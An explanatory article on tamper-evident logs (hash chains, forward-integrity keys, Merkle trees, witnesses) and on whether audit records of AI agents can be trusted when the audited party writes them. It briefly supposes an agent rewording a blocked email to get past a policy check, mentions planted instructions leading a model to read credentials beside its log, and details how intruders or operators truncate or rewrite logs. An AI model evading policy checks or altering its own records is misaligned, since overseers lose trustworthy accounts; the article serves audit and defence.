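# Tamper-evident append-only logs and the independence of audit records from the audited process

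## What a log must show before an audit can rely on it

A log is a record of events that a program or its operators write as the events happen. In an append-only log, a writer may add entries but may not change or remove earlier ones. A log is tamper-evident if a reader can detect a change to a committed entry without trusting the log's keeper. Auditors and accident investigators have long used logs to learn what a machine or an organisation did. Firms now also offer them as evidence about AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Very often the party under examination writes the record, stores it and holds the keys that protect it.

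*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) presents a fictional teaching case in which a firm says that a person approves every external email its agent sends. On 6 March, the agent emails an attachment to a press address after its own chat window registers a confirmation. The mail gateway, a server which every external email must pass through, logs the delivery. The authorization server, which issues and logs permissions, has no record of a permission for that email.

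An outsider can't check whether the firm kept its promise until somebody settles what "approves" means. Zhao's rewritten claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. Each email must fall within a permission that lists the recipient and the attachment, and a signed-in person must have approved that permission before the email went out. Zhao also identifies the relevant records and the system that writes each one: the agent's own log, the authorization server's log of permissions and the gateway's log of deliveries.

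One unapproved email contradicts the claim, provided the log of permissions is complete (otherwise the permission may have existed and gone missing). Supporting the claim is much harder, because an auditor needs evidence that some record captured every relevant email in March, and then has to match each one to a permission. If the record that would settle the matter has disappeared, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor reports which record is missing. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), the framework on which Zhao builds, proves that if a log omits even one field on which a rule depends, the rule can't be checked, however many other entries the log contains.

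### Integrity, completeness and truth

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the writer committed them. If the agent's log correctly recorded the press address as the recipient on 6 March, and an administrator later replaced it with the address of the firm's lawyers, the log would no longer have integrity. Cryptography deals well with this kind of failure.

Completeness means that every relevant event is in the log. In Zhao's case, the gateway shows four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log has only three. Every signature on the log is valid, but an auditor can't tell from the signatures whether the agent sent the fourth email by a route it doesn't log, the log dropped an entry, or a person used the same account.

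Even working software can leave events out of its log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of the records that agent software keeps, describes a case in SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent. When the model asks for three actions in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply, asks for a single action, and saves a record that contains neither the reply nor the rejection. Every entry in that record is correct, and Dai and colleagues found the gap only because they kept a second record outside the software. An omission can also change the meaning of the entries that remain. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log omits the first attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the email was approved without trouble or reworded to get around the policy.

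A log entry that has never been altered can still have been false when it was written. Some agent products can run with every confirmation answered in advance, and Dai and colleagues ran three of them that way. If such a product logged each automatic answer as the user's own, the log would contain approvals that nobody gave, even if no one had tampered with it.

A log fails on truth if an entry is false when it is committed, and on integrity if the entry is changed afterwards. If the software turns a failed test into a passed one before it writes the entry, a hash chain (in which each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before it) will preserve the false result just as it would a true one. Financial auditors use a similar distinction. The auditing standard ISA 315, which Zhao borrows from, separates "occurrence", meaning that recorded events happened, from "completeness", meaning that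 every event was recorded. The firm's claim about its emails needs both, since "every" depends on completeness and "approves" depends on the truth of the entries.

### Tamper-evident and tamper-proof

Zhao lists "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof" among six claims that operators commonly make, and says no evidence could establish the tamper-proof part. A tamper-proof log is one that nobody can alter. Ordinary systems offer weaker protection that is described in similar terms. For instance, Linux has an append-only setting that stops programs from overwriting what is already in a file. An administrator with full rights can remove the setting, edit the file and restore the setting, and the file will look as it should.

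A tamper-evident log is designed so that if someone manages to edit it, the edit leaves a mismatch. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) traces the idea to Saltzer and Schroeder's principles of secure design, one of which holds that a system that cannot prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. This protection is weaker than prevention, since someone has to check the log against a value that the person who edited it could not also edit. Even then, a mismatch doesn't restore the original entry or identify who changed it.

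### Hashes, authentication codes, signatures and timestamps

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. Dang (2012), in *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)*, says that digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. *Hash Functions*, a reference page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the properties this depends on, two of which matter most for logs. Second-preimage resistance means that nobody can feasibly find a different input with the same digest as a given one, so a log's keeper can't alter an entry undetected if an outsider already holds its digest. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same digest. An audit needs this property when the log's writer is the suspect, because a dishonest writer could otherwise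 prepare two versions of an entry with the same digest before committing either.

NIST puts the collision resistance of SHA-256, a common hash function with a 256-bit digest, at 128 bits, which means finding a collision should take roughly 2¹²⁸ computations. These estimates can turn out wrong. After researchers published an attack on the older SHA-1, NIST deprecated it in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. Computing a hash also requires no secret, so anyone who can edit both the entry and the stored digest can replace the two together. The reader must therefore get the digest through a channel that person doesn't control.

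A message authentication code adds a secret key. The writer computes a tag from the key and the message, and a reader who has the same key recomputes it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, specify the usual construction, which runs a hash function H twice:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K₀ ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K₀ ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here M is the message, K₀ is the key K adjusted to the hash function's block size, ipad and opad are fixed bit patterns, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive-or), and ‖ joins them end to end. A valid tag shows that someone who knew the key produced it for exactly this message. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so, as Sönmez Turan and Brandão note, the assurance does not transfer to third parties. An auditor who holds the key may be satisfied by a valid tag but has no way to convince a court that she didn't compute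 it herself.

A digital signature removes that difficulty by using two keys. The signer makes signatures with a private key and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. A recipient can therefore show the signature to a third party as evidence, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which adds that the security of the whole system depends on keeping the private key secret. Secrecy protects the signer against forgers, but it doesn't help an auditor who suspects the signer, because an operator with its own private key can sign a rewritten log as easily as the original. Nian and colleagues grade a log's integrity, from lowest to highest, as none, append-only, hash-chained or signed. Their scale doesn't consider who holds the key, so a log signed by its own operator can get the top grade. Records that must last for decades face another risk, because quantum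 computers threaten the current signature standards. The US government approved two new standards in August 2024 for that reason, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures*.

A timestamp is evidence that some data existed before a particular time. Adams (2001), in *Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, describes an authority that issues timestamps on request, and the reader has to trust its clock and its honesty. The authority may be an independent third party, but Adams also allows an organisation to run one for internal use, and those timestamps are only about as trustworthy as the organisation itself. Even an accurate timestamp doesn't show exactly when the data was created, and it is no evidence that the event described took place. An operator could also have two versions of a log timestamped on the same day and later produce the more convenient one.

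### How an AI agent is put together, and who writes its log

Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes the main parts of an agent and warns that usage of the terms varies. The model takes in text and outputs text. It has no memory between calls, and it can't send an email itself, only output a request to send one. The harness is the software that calls the model, carries out those requests and determines when to stop. Tools are the functions the harness can run, such as a mail client or a command line. The harness and tools run on a host machine, often with a sandbox, a closed-off environment for executing code. The model usually runs elsewhere, on a model provider's servers.

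To send one email, the harness passes the conversation so far to the provider. The reply contains a structured request to run the mail tool with a certain recipient and file. The harness may show the user a confirmation box. It then runs the tool and includes the result in its next call to the model. The provider can keep a copy of the request, but its only information about the sending comes from the harness. The mail gateway has a record of the delivery but not of what led to it. Only the harness handles the whole sequence, so it is the convenient place to write the log.

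In all sixteen agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited, only the harness wrote the records. Thirteen kept nothing that an outsider could check without trusting the software, and the other three kept an append-only log written by that same software. A language model reached these verdicts by reading the source code, and it had to cite a file and line for each. A model from another vendor also found no framework with a record an outsider could check, though the study's human annotators didn't review this property.

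A harness can still write the log when the log is stored elsewhere. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The first design put the log, harness and sandbox in a single container (an isolated software environment), so the log was lost if the container failed. The later design stores the log separately, but the harness still writes the entries. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces*, that log holds every model call, tool call and result, and Anthropic runs the agent for the customer. Someone other than the customer therefore keeps the log, which helps in an audit of the customer but much less in an audit of Anthropic.

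### Who might alter the record

How much any of these protections is worth depends on who wants to change the record and what that party can reach. Roughly in rising order of power, the candidates are these:

1. An outside intruder breaks in over a network. At first the intruder reaches only what the compromised program could reach. With full control of the machine, the intruder can read every key on it and rewrite every file, the log included.

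2. The audited process is the program, agent or organisation whose conduct the audit examines; here it means the running agent. It needs no break-in. It supplies the content of the entries, and it can reach whatever shares its environment. In Anthropic's first design, code that the model generated ran in the same container as the access credentials, so an attacker who planted instructions in a document only had to get the model to read its own surroundings. The log was in that container as well, and a signing key kept there would have been just as easy to read.

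3. The operator's administrator has legitimate access to the host machine. He or she can switch logging off, set back the clock, copy the signing key or restore an old backup over a newer log. Another department's systems are usually out of reach, and so are copies that an outside party holds.

4. The operator as a whole can give orders to all its administrators. Zhao's case is weaker against this adversary than it first looks. Zhao counts only the agent and the team that runs it as the audited party, and assumes that the gateway and the authorization server, which other teams run, record accurately and lie beyond its control. That is reasonable if suspicion falls on the agent or its team. A regulator who suspects the firm has three logs that one management could bring into agreement, and in Zhao's worksheet nobody outside the firm holds even a digest of the agent's log.

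5. The log's keeper stores the log and answers everyone who asks to read it. Often the keeper is the operator, though it may be an outside service. A dishonest keeper can withhold entries, or give the auditor one version and a customer another, each consistent in itself. A keeper without the writer's private key can't forge signed entries, but a keeper working with the operator has that key too. A reader with a single copy of the log can then run every check correctly and find nothing wrong, and will learn of the fraud only by comparing that copy with something another party holds.

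## Hash chains and keys that are erased after use

A hash chain ties the entries of a log together so that one short value depends on all of them. The writer computes a fingerprint for each new entry from the entry's text and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

H is a cryptographic hash function, mᵢ is the text of entry i, and ‖ again joins two strings end to end. The starting value h₀ can be any value the writer and reader agree on, such as a row of zeros. The latest fingerprint is called the head of the chain.

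### A chain of four entries

Suppose an agent that handles email produces four log entries one morning. The fingerprints below are invented and have four characters each instead of SHA-256's sixty-four.

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 agent starts | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:04 report sent to press address | 7c1e | b350 |
| 3 | 09:05 inbox read | b350 | 49af |
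| 4 | 09:10 agent stops | 49af | e2d8 |

An administrator later changes entry 2 to "09:04 report sent to lawyers". A reader who recomputes the chain now gets 1f96 for entry 2, but the log still has b350. If the administrator overwrites b350 with 1f96, entry 2 passes and entry 3 fails, because entry 3's hash, 49af, was computed from b350. Swapping two entries, or removing one from the middle, breaks the chain in the same way.

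But the administrator can go on to recompute the hashes of entries 2 to 4 and store the results, 1f96, 83c7 and 5d0b. Hashing requires no secret, so the new chain passes every check a reader can run on it. The only trace is that the head is now 5d0b instead of e2d8, and a reader will notice that only if someone beyond the administrator's reach recorded e2d8 beforehand.

That person doesn't need a copy of the log, because second-preimage resistance stops the administrator from changing entry 2 and still getting e2d8. (She could match a four-character hash in about 65,000 tries, but matching a 256-bit hash is infeasible.) Merkle trees and witnesses add the machinery needed to publish heads that many readers can rely on.

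Some machines can't send out the head of their hash chain after every entry. In the 1990s, the cryptographers Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey considered an electronic wallet that connects to a bank's computer only occasionally. Between connections, the wallet has to protect its own log.

### A key for every entry

With an authentication code, an administrator can't make a valid tag without the key. But the machine needs the key to write its log, so an intruder with full control can read the key and put new tags on whatever he has rewritten. If the machine instead replaces its key after each entry and erases the old one, the intruder finds only the newest key.

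Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee named the resulting property forward integrity in a 1997 technical report, *Forward Integrity for Secure Audit Logs*. A log has forward integrity if an attacker who takes over the machine, and so learns its current key, can't undetectably alter entries that the machine sealed before the takeover. To seal an entry is to compute a chained fingerprint, tag or signature for it. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit Bellare and Yee with the first definition, and count inserting, deleting and reordering entries as alterations too.

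Bellare and Yee's scheme divides time into periods, each with its own key. The machine numbers and tags each entry, and at the end of a period it writes a final entry that records how many there were, then moves on to the next key. All the entries in a period share a key, so an intruder who arrives halfway through a period can still rewrite the entries from its first half.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), change the key after every single entry. They published a journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, the following year. Their scheme works like this:

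1. The logging machine picks a random secret A₀ and sends it, encrypted and signed, to a trusted machine, perhaps a server in a locked room. The trusted machine sends a confirmation, and both messages go into the log. From then on the trusted machine expects a log to exist, so an intruder can't delete the whole file and pretend that nobody ever started one.
2. For entry j, the logging machine encrypts the data under a key that it derives from Aⱼ and the entry's type. This hides old entries from an intruder. It isn't needed for detecting changes.
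3. It computes the chained value Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ, Wⱼ), where Cⱼ is the encrypted data and Wⱼ the entry's type. This is the hash chain from the example, with the type added.
4. It computes the tag Zⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ), a message authentication code on the chained value under the current key, and stores it with the entry.
5. It computes the next key, Aⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash", Aⱼ), and overwrites Aⱼ.
6. To close the log, it writes a final entry and erases the last key. The trusted machine, which has A₀, can derive every key in turn and check the finished log.

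Step 5 provides the protection. A good hash function is easy to compute, but working back from an output to an input is infeasible, a property called preimage resistance. Whoever holds A₁₀₀₁ can therefore compute A₁₀₀₂ and every later key, but not A₁₀₀₀.

Several current systems use the same idea. The log collector syslog-ng has a module that offers forward integrity, documented in its *secure-logging* manual page. *Forward Secure Sealing for Audit Logs* records the decision to seal logs this way on Ghaf, a platform built from several virtual machines. One requirement is that a stolen current key must not allow an attacker to forge past entries. Journald, the default logging service on many Linux distributions, can seal its log at fixed intervals, such as every fifteen minutes. In *Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice*, Dörre and Ottenhues found flaws in how journald applied the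 seals, one of which let an attacker forge entries for any past moment that the checking tool would not detect. The cryptography was sound, and they proposed patches for the most serious flaws.

### A break-in after entry 1,000

Suppose an intruder gains full control of the machine just after it has sealed entry 1,000 and replaced its key. He finds 1,000 sealed entries and one secret, A₁₀₀₁.

Suppose the intruder changes entry 400. He can recompute the chained values from there on, because that requires no secret key. He can't make valid new tags for entry 400 or the 600 entries after it, because the logging machine has erased the keys. The trusted machine can still derive those keys from A₀, so it will detect the change when it checks the tags. The intruder also can't read the old entries, because he can't derive their encryption keys.

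The attacker can write whatever he wants from entry 1,001 onwards, because he has the current key and can compute all the later ones. For example, he can seal false entries that show no activity. Schneier and Kelsey state that no security measure can protect entries written after the takeover.

Worse, the reader doesn't know when the takeover happened. The tags on entries 1,000 and 1,001 are equally valid, and forward integrity protects only the entries made before the takeover. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an attacker might log a phony break-in hours after the real one. An investigator who believed it would treat the attacker's entries from those hours as protected.

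If the intruder arrives after the machine has tagged entry 1,000 but before it has replaced the key, he learns A₁₀₀₀ and can rewrite that entry as well. Schneier and Kelsey deal with this in a footnote, but it matters because the entries just before a takeover often record the break-in. The exposed stretch is longer with journald's periodic seals, and Dörre and Ottenhues accept that the whole interval in which the break-in happens is unprotected.

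In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a verifier who isn't fully trusted can recompute the chain herself and send only the last chained value and its tag to the trusted machine. Schneier and Kelsey reason that if the last tag is valid, everything before it is intact. Ma and Tsudik show that this fails after a takeover. The intruder changes entry 950, recomputes the chained values up to entry 1,000 and leaves the old tags in place, although they no longer match. He then writes entry 1,001 and tags it correctly with A₁₀₀₁. When the verifier sends the last value and its tag, the trusted machine confirms them.

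Ma and Tsudik call this delayed detection, because the trusted machine can detect the forgery from the old tags once it receives the log and checks them all. They add that Schneier and Kelsey never mention checking every tag. Doing so takes only some computation, but a reader who doesn't know about this check may act on a forged log in the meantime.

### Removing the newest entries

The intruder is probably interested in entries 951 to 1,000, which record his break-in, rather than entry 400. If he deletes those 50 entries, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain with valid tags. This is called a truncation attack, and it also works against a plain hash chain. For example, removing entry 4 from the morning's email log leaves a valid chain of three entries.

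Schneier and Kelsey believed that the trusted machine would notice the deletion the next time the two machines made contact. According to Ma and Tsudik, it won't unless it knows how many entries to expect. Schneier and Kelsey are right if the log was closed before the intrusion, because a shortened log would need its own closing entry and the intruder lacks the key to make one. A log still in use has no closing entry, so Ma and Tsudik are right that the trusted machine needs the expected count to tell whether entries are missing from the end.

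After cutting the log back to entry 950, though, the intruder cannot extend it, because adding the next entry requires A₉₅₁, which the machine erased long ago. He can blame a crash for the log ending there (and perhaps cause one), which may be convincing if nobody saw the machine working afterwards.

One remedy is a single running tag for the whole log. Ma and Tsudik compute it as

μᵢ = H(μᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(Aᵢ, mᵢ))

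and have the machine erase both the previous running tag and the tag on the individual entry. After entry 1,000 the intruder finds only μ₁₀₀₀. A log that ends at entry 950 needs μ₉₅₀, which he can't compute without the old keys. The log also gets smaller, since Schneier and Kelsey's scheme with 256-bit hashes and tags adds 512 bits to every entry. The drawback is that when the running tag fails, the reader learns only that something in the log is wrong, possibly among millions of entries.

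The machine could save its running tag from time to time, so that a reader can narrow down the damage. But an intruder who finds a saved μ₉₅₀, which he would otherwise lack, can put it back as the running tag and delete all the later entries. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a logging system for Linux that encrypts its saved tags for this reason. An intruder could also roll the log back using an old backup of the whole log that still contains its running tag.

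Regular "still alive" entries make a stopped log easier to notice. If the machine writes one every minute and the log ends at 13:20, then either the machine stopped at 13:20 or somebody cut the log. A mail server's record of receiving messages from the machine at 14:00 would show that the log was cut. Bellare and Yee's end-of-period entries and journald's seals work similarly, because a missing period leaves a visible gap. Ma and Tsudik object that most logs record events as they happen, at uneven intervals, and that forcing a machine to log at a fixed rate wastes its capacity. A short extra entry each minute seems to use little capacity, but it can't show whether the log was cut if the machine could also have crashed.

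The strongest remedy is to store the head with an outside party. If that party holds Y₉₈₀, the log has to reach at least entry 980 and produce that value, so the intruder can remove only later entries undetected. Koisser and Sadeghi (2023) design such an arrangement for smart devices in *Accountability of Things*. A device sends the hash and time of each entry, along with a value from its hash chain, to a notary, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator. The connection may be unreliable, so the chain is meant to expose changes to entries the device hasn't yet reported.

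Schneier and Kelsey describe a version that doesn't need a notary. Two machines exchange their current chained values, and each writes the other's value into its own log. An electronic wallet would do this whenever it traded money with another wallet, so many other wallets would hold values from its log. Anyone who later altered the wallet's history would have to alter those logs too.

How often to send the head is a trade-off that Schneier and Kelsey leave to the system's designer. If break-ins happened once a minute, the machine would need to report at least that often and might as well send the entries themselves. They consider their scheme useful only where there is no permanent, reliable connection to a trusted machine. Most AI agents don't fit this condition well, because they run on servers with a network connection all day.

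### Verifiers who can forge

Anyone who can check an authentication code can also make one, so a verifier who holds A₀ can write a completely different log with a correct tag on every entry.

This is why Schneier and Kelsey don't give A₀ to ordinary verifiers. The trusted machine checks the tag for them and gives them decryption keys for the entries they may read. Those keys come from the Aⱼ by a one-way process, so a verifier can't recover a key that makes tags from them. But every check depends on the trusted machine being reachable, and that machine, or anyone who breaks into it, can forge the log.

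They offer a partial answer for cases where an ordinary machine has to serve as the trusted one. The logging machine announces at the start how many entries its log will have. The trusted machine computes the final key and all the decryption keys, then deletes A₀. Somebody who breaks into it later can read the log and write its closing entry, but can't change anything else. Another option is to split A₀ among several machines so that a certain number have to cooperate to recover it.

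Ma and Tsudik first try to remove the online check while keeping shared secrets. The logging machine maintains two running tags, each with its own starting key. A verifier gets one key and can check the log on her own, while the trusted machine keeps the other. If the verifier forges a log, she can fool other verifiers who hold the same key, but she can't produce the trusted machine's tag. Ma and Tsudik concede that the scheme still allows delayed detection, because the forgery lasts until the trusted machine checks the log.

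Public-key signatures remove the problem because readers never need the private key, which the logging machine keeps replacing as before. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) extended Schneier and Kelsey's approach with such signatures, separating the creation of a log from its verification. According to Ma and Tsudik, Logcrypt needs no online server and resists delayed-detection attacks, but an intruder can still truncate the log.

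Ma and Tsudik's own public-key scheme also deals with truncation. A certification authority, an organisation that confirms who owns a public key, certifies the machine's public key, and the certificate becomes the first log entry. The machine then combines each new signature with the earlier ones into one signature for the whole log, replaces its private key and erases the old one. Anyone with a copy of the log can check it.

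Signing is much slower than hashing. On a 1.73 GHz laptop, the fastest of the three signature schemes that Ma and Tsudik tested took 5.55 milliseconds to sign an entry and update the key, which limits the laptop to about 180 entries a second. Checking 10,000 entries took between about 21 seconds and five and a half minutes, depending on the scheme. Computers have become faster since 2008, but they also produce log entries at a higher rate.

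### An honest machine at the moment of sealing

Schneier and Kelsey call the logging machine "untrusted", but they don't generally expect it to be compromised. Ma and Tsudik assume that no attacker controls it when the log begins. Forward integrity protects only the entries written before an attacker takes over the machine, so the machine must have behaved properly for some time before the takeover.

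Erasing keys after use protects entries written before an intruder takes over the machine. It doesn't protect any entries from the operator, who controls the machine before the first one is written. The operator can copy the initial key, A₀, before the machine erases it, wait to see what happens, and then rewrite the entire log. The trusted machine will derive the same keys from A₀ and find every tag correct. Public-key signatures don't help, because the operator can also keep a copy of the first private key, and a certificate identifies the key's owner without proving that the key was erased.

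Even an honest operator may fail to erase a key. Dörre and Ottenhues note that secure erasure is hard to achieve and a research topic in its own right. An old key can survive in a backup or a virtual machine snapshot.

Schneier and Kelsey hope to cover a computer whose own user might want to "rewrite history", but for that they also rely on physical tamper-resistance and periodic inspection. Hardware can keep a key away from the person in charge. In *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023) generate their log's key material in a hardware security module, a device built to keep secrets from its host, and store a copy on a separate machine. Even assuming that the intruder never gets the module's secrets, they can authenticate entries only up to the moment malicious code gains full privileges.

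A head held outside the operator's reach protects better against a dishonest operator, because anyone who holds it can detect later changes to the entries it covers, whatever keys the operator has kept. But it covers only what the machine had written when the head was recorded. Suppose the software that runs the email agent had logged "report sent to lawyers" at 09:04, when the message was actually going to the press. The morning's fingerprints would have been 7c1e, 1f96, 83c7 and 5d0b from the start, and an outsider who wrote down 5d0b at 09:10 would later confirm, correctly, that nobody had changed the log.

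## Merkle trees, published checkpoints and witnesses

A copy of a log's head protects the log only if the log's keeper can't tamper with the copy. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) found a place for such a copy while working on a related problem, how to certify when a client's document existed. They assumed that the certifying service might be corrupt. A client could persuade it to backdate an invention, and the service's signature would make the false date look genuine.

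Their answer is to leave pieces of the service's record with its customers:

1. A client sends the service the hash of a document. The document itself stays private.
2. The service returns a signed and numbered certificate with the time and the client's hash. The certificate also contains the previous client's time, identity number and hash, plus a hash of the linking information in the previous certificate. The certificates therefore form a hash chain.
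3. When the next request comes in, the service tells the client who made it.

Someone who doubts the date on certificate 500 can ask client 501 for her certificate, which has to contain client 500's hash, and then go on to client 502 or back to client 499. The service can't insert a back-dated document into the sequence, because it has already issued the certificates on either side. It can't post-date a document either, since the certificate would need hashes from requests that nobody has made yet.

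Haber and Stornetta concede that their scheme still allows one fraud, inventing a run of certificates so long that even the most suspicious doubter would give up checking it. The scheme also fails if clients lose their certificates. A second version links each certificate to several before and several after it, so a doubter can continue checking through any one of them.

They also saw a use for time-stamping in ordinary business records. A firm seldom knows when it writes a document that the document will later incriminate it. If the firm adds the hash of every document to a daily log and has the log time-stamped each evening, it will be too late to alter the document without detection once trouble appears. This works less well when the trouble is noticed before the evening time-stamp. If an agent sends a report to the wrong address at 09:04 and its operator notices at 09:30, the operator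 has until that evening to change the log.

### Where to put the head

Haber and Stornetta's first scheme spreads the links among clients and never publishes a single value. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, combine many documents' hashes into one and propose printing it in a daily newspaper advertisement. Libraries in many places would keep the newspaper on microfilm, which would make tampering very difficult. On a mailing list, May (1994) quoted an announcement of a service that would produce such combined hashes less than a minute apart and make them widely available. The announcement's writer knew of no court that had yet tested the method.

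A checkpoint is a published hash of this kind together with the number of entries it covers. The log's operator usually signs it. Operators can send checkpoints to timestamp authorities, public blockchains or witnesses, as well as to newspapers. A witness is an outside party that signs a checkpoint after confirming that it extends the last one the witness saw.

| Where the checkpoint goes | What a reader has to assume | How long a new entry waits for protection |
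|---|---|---|
| Other clients' certificates | Some neighbouring clients are real, honest and kept their certificates | Until the next client makes a request |
| Daily newspaper | Copies survive, and the reader can find the right advertisement | Up to a day |
| Timestamp authority | The authority is honest, its clock is right and its key is secret | Seconds after the operator asks |
| Public blockchain | No group controls enough of the network to rewrite its history | On Bitcoin, roughly ten minutes to an hour |
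| Witnesses | Enough witnesses are honest and independent of the operator | Until enough of them sign, which can take seconds |

The Bitcoin figure is a range because the network adds a block about every ten minutes on average, and cautious users wait for several more blocks. All these times start when the operator sends a checkpoint. An operator who sends checkpoints only once a week leaves some entries exposed for a week, however fast the witnesses are.

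A dishonest operator can commit two versions of its log to a blockchain and later produce the more convenient one, which is the same weakness that Adams describes in timestamps. The operator can remove most of this risk by announcing in advance the one account that will publish all its checkpoints, because readers can then see any second version. A newspaper advertisement that always appears under the same heading has the same effect.

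Each of these places also depends on the hash function. Haber and Stornetta point out that breaking a time-stamping service's hash function casts doubt on every timestamp it ever issued, whereas past payments remain valid after a payment system's cryptography is broken. Clients can renew a timestamp with a stronger function before the old one fails. Bayer and colleagues correct a mistake in the original advice on renewal. The client has to submit the document together with its old certificate, because a new timestamp on the certificate alone would still rely on the old hash of the document.

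### A tree of seven entries

A reader who wants to check one old entry against the current head of a hash chain has to recompute every fingerprint from that entry onwards, so she needs all the later entries. Bayer and colleagues reduce this work by arranging the hashes in a tree, a structure that the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used for a directory of encryption keys.

This example follows one in *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013), a specification for public logs of the certificates that authenticate websites. The log has seven entries. T₁ is the hash of entry 1, T₁₋₂ is the hash covering entries 1 and 2, and so on up to the root, T₁₋₇, which covers the whole log.

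```
                     T₁₋₇
                  /        \
             T₁₋₄            T₅₋₇
            /    \          /    \
        T₁₋₂      T₃₋₄   T₅₋₆     T₇
        /  \      /  \   /  \
      T₁    T₂  T₃   T₄ T₅   T₆
```

Each hash comes either from an entry or from the two hashes below it:

T₁ = H(0 ‖ entry 1)

T₁₋₂ = H(1 ‖ T₁ ‖ T₂)

T₁₋₇ = H(1 ‖ T₁₋₄ ‖ T₅₋₇)

The leading 0 or 1 distinguishes the two kinds of input. Without it, the log's keeper could join T₁ and T₂ and pass off the result as a single log entry whose hash is T₁₋₂.

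At every fork, the left branch takes the largest power of two that is smaller than the number of entries being split. Seven entries split into four and three, and the three split into two and one. The shape of the tree therefore depends only on the number of entries, and once a left branch is full, its hash never changes.

Suppose a reader has entry 1 and a checkpoint with size 7 and root T₁₋₇. She wants to know whether the entry is in the log. The keeper sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of T₂, T₃₋₄ and T₅₋₇, and she does the following:

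1. She hashes entry 1 to get T₁.
2. She combines T₁ with T₂ to get T₁₋₂.
3. She combines T₁₋₂ with T₃₋₄ to get T₁₋₄.
4. She combines T₁₋₄ with T₅₋₇ and compares the result with the root in her checkpoint.

If the keeper had changed entry 1, the reader would start from a different T₁. The keeper would need to replace the other three hashes with ones that led to the same root, and the hash function's collision resistance makes such replacements infeasible to find. The reader never sees the other six entries, which helps when they are confidential, although she could guess a very short entry and test the guess against its hash.

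### Showing that a log has only grown

An inclusion proof applies to one checkpoint. An auditor who returns every week also needs to know that this week's log still contains all of last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order. A consistency proof lets the auditor check this without receiving the entries.

Suppose the auditor's old checkpoint covered three entries. Its root was T₁₋₃ = H(1 ‖ T₁₋₂ ‖ T₃), since three entries split into two and one. Her new checkpoint covers seven entries, with root T₁₋₇. The keeper sends her T₃, T₄, T₁₋₂ and T₅₋₇.

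She first combines T₁₋₂ with T₃ and checks that the result is the old root. Then she combines T₃ with T₄ to get T₃₋₄, T₁₋₂ with T₃₋₄ to get T₁₋₄, and T₁₋₄ with T₅₋₇, and checks that the result is the new root, T₁₋₇. Because T₁₋₂ and T₃ go into both calculations, the first three entries must be the same under both roots. If the keeper had replaced entry 2 in the meantime, the two roots would require different values of T₁₋₂.

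The proof from four entries to seven is a single hash, T₅₋₇. The first four entries fill a whole branch, so the old root is T₁₋₄, which the auditor already has. She combines it with T₅₋₇ and compares the result with the new root.

These proofs are short because an inclusion proof needs at most one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries therefore has at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which is about 20 for a million entries and 30 for a billion. Laurie and colleagues give a limit for consistency proofs that is one hash higher. The proof from three to seven entries reaches that limit, with four hashes.

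### Measurements on 80 million events

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach built a log on a Merkle tree that they call a history tree. According to Laurie and colleagues, Certificate Transparency uses essentially the same tree, except that it handles trees that aren't full differently.

Crosby and Wallach never trust the log's keeper, whereas Schneier and Kelsey assume that the logging machine behaves honestly until someone breaks in. In Crosby and Wallach's model, the keeper alone writes and signs the log, and auditors repeatedly demand inclusion and consistency proofs from the keeper.

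For the tests, they collected four million system messages from thirteen of their department's servers over 106 hours, then fed these into the log twenty times to get 80 million events. Repeating the data probably makes little difference to the proof sizes, which depend mainly on the number of events and their positions in the log.

| Proof | Average or range of sizes |
|---|---|
| Inclusion of a random event from anywhere in the log | 3,100 bytes |
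| Inclusion of a random event from the latest five million | 2,400 bytes |
| Consistency between checkpoints, from two to two million events apart | 1,200 to 2,500 bytes |

With a hash chain, proving that a random event was in the log would take an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes. The 3,100-byte proofs are still several times the theoretical minimum of 540 bytes (27 hashes of 20 bytes each), partly because each hash in the tree came with 20 bytes of labels for searching. The proofs also contained a path to the newest event in addition to the one being proved.

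Using a single processor core from 2009, the computer could produce 8,600 inclusion proofs a second for recent events, which were in memory, but only 32 a second for events scattered across the disk. It could add 1,750 events a second while signing a checkpoint for each one, far more than the ten or so a second that the department's servers had produced.

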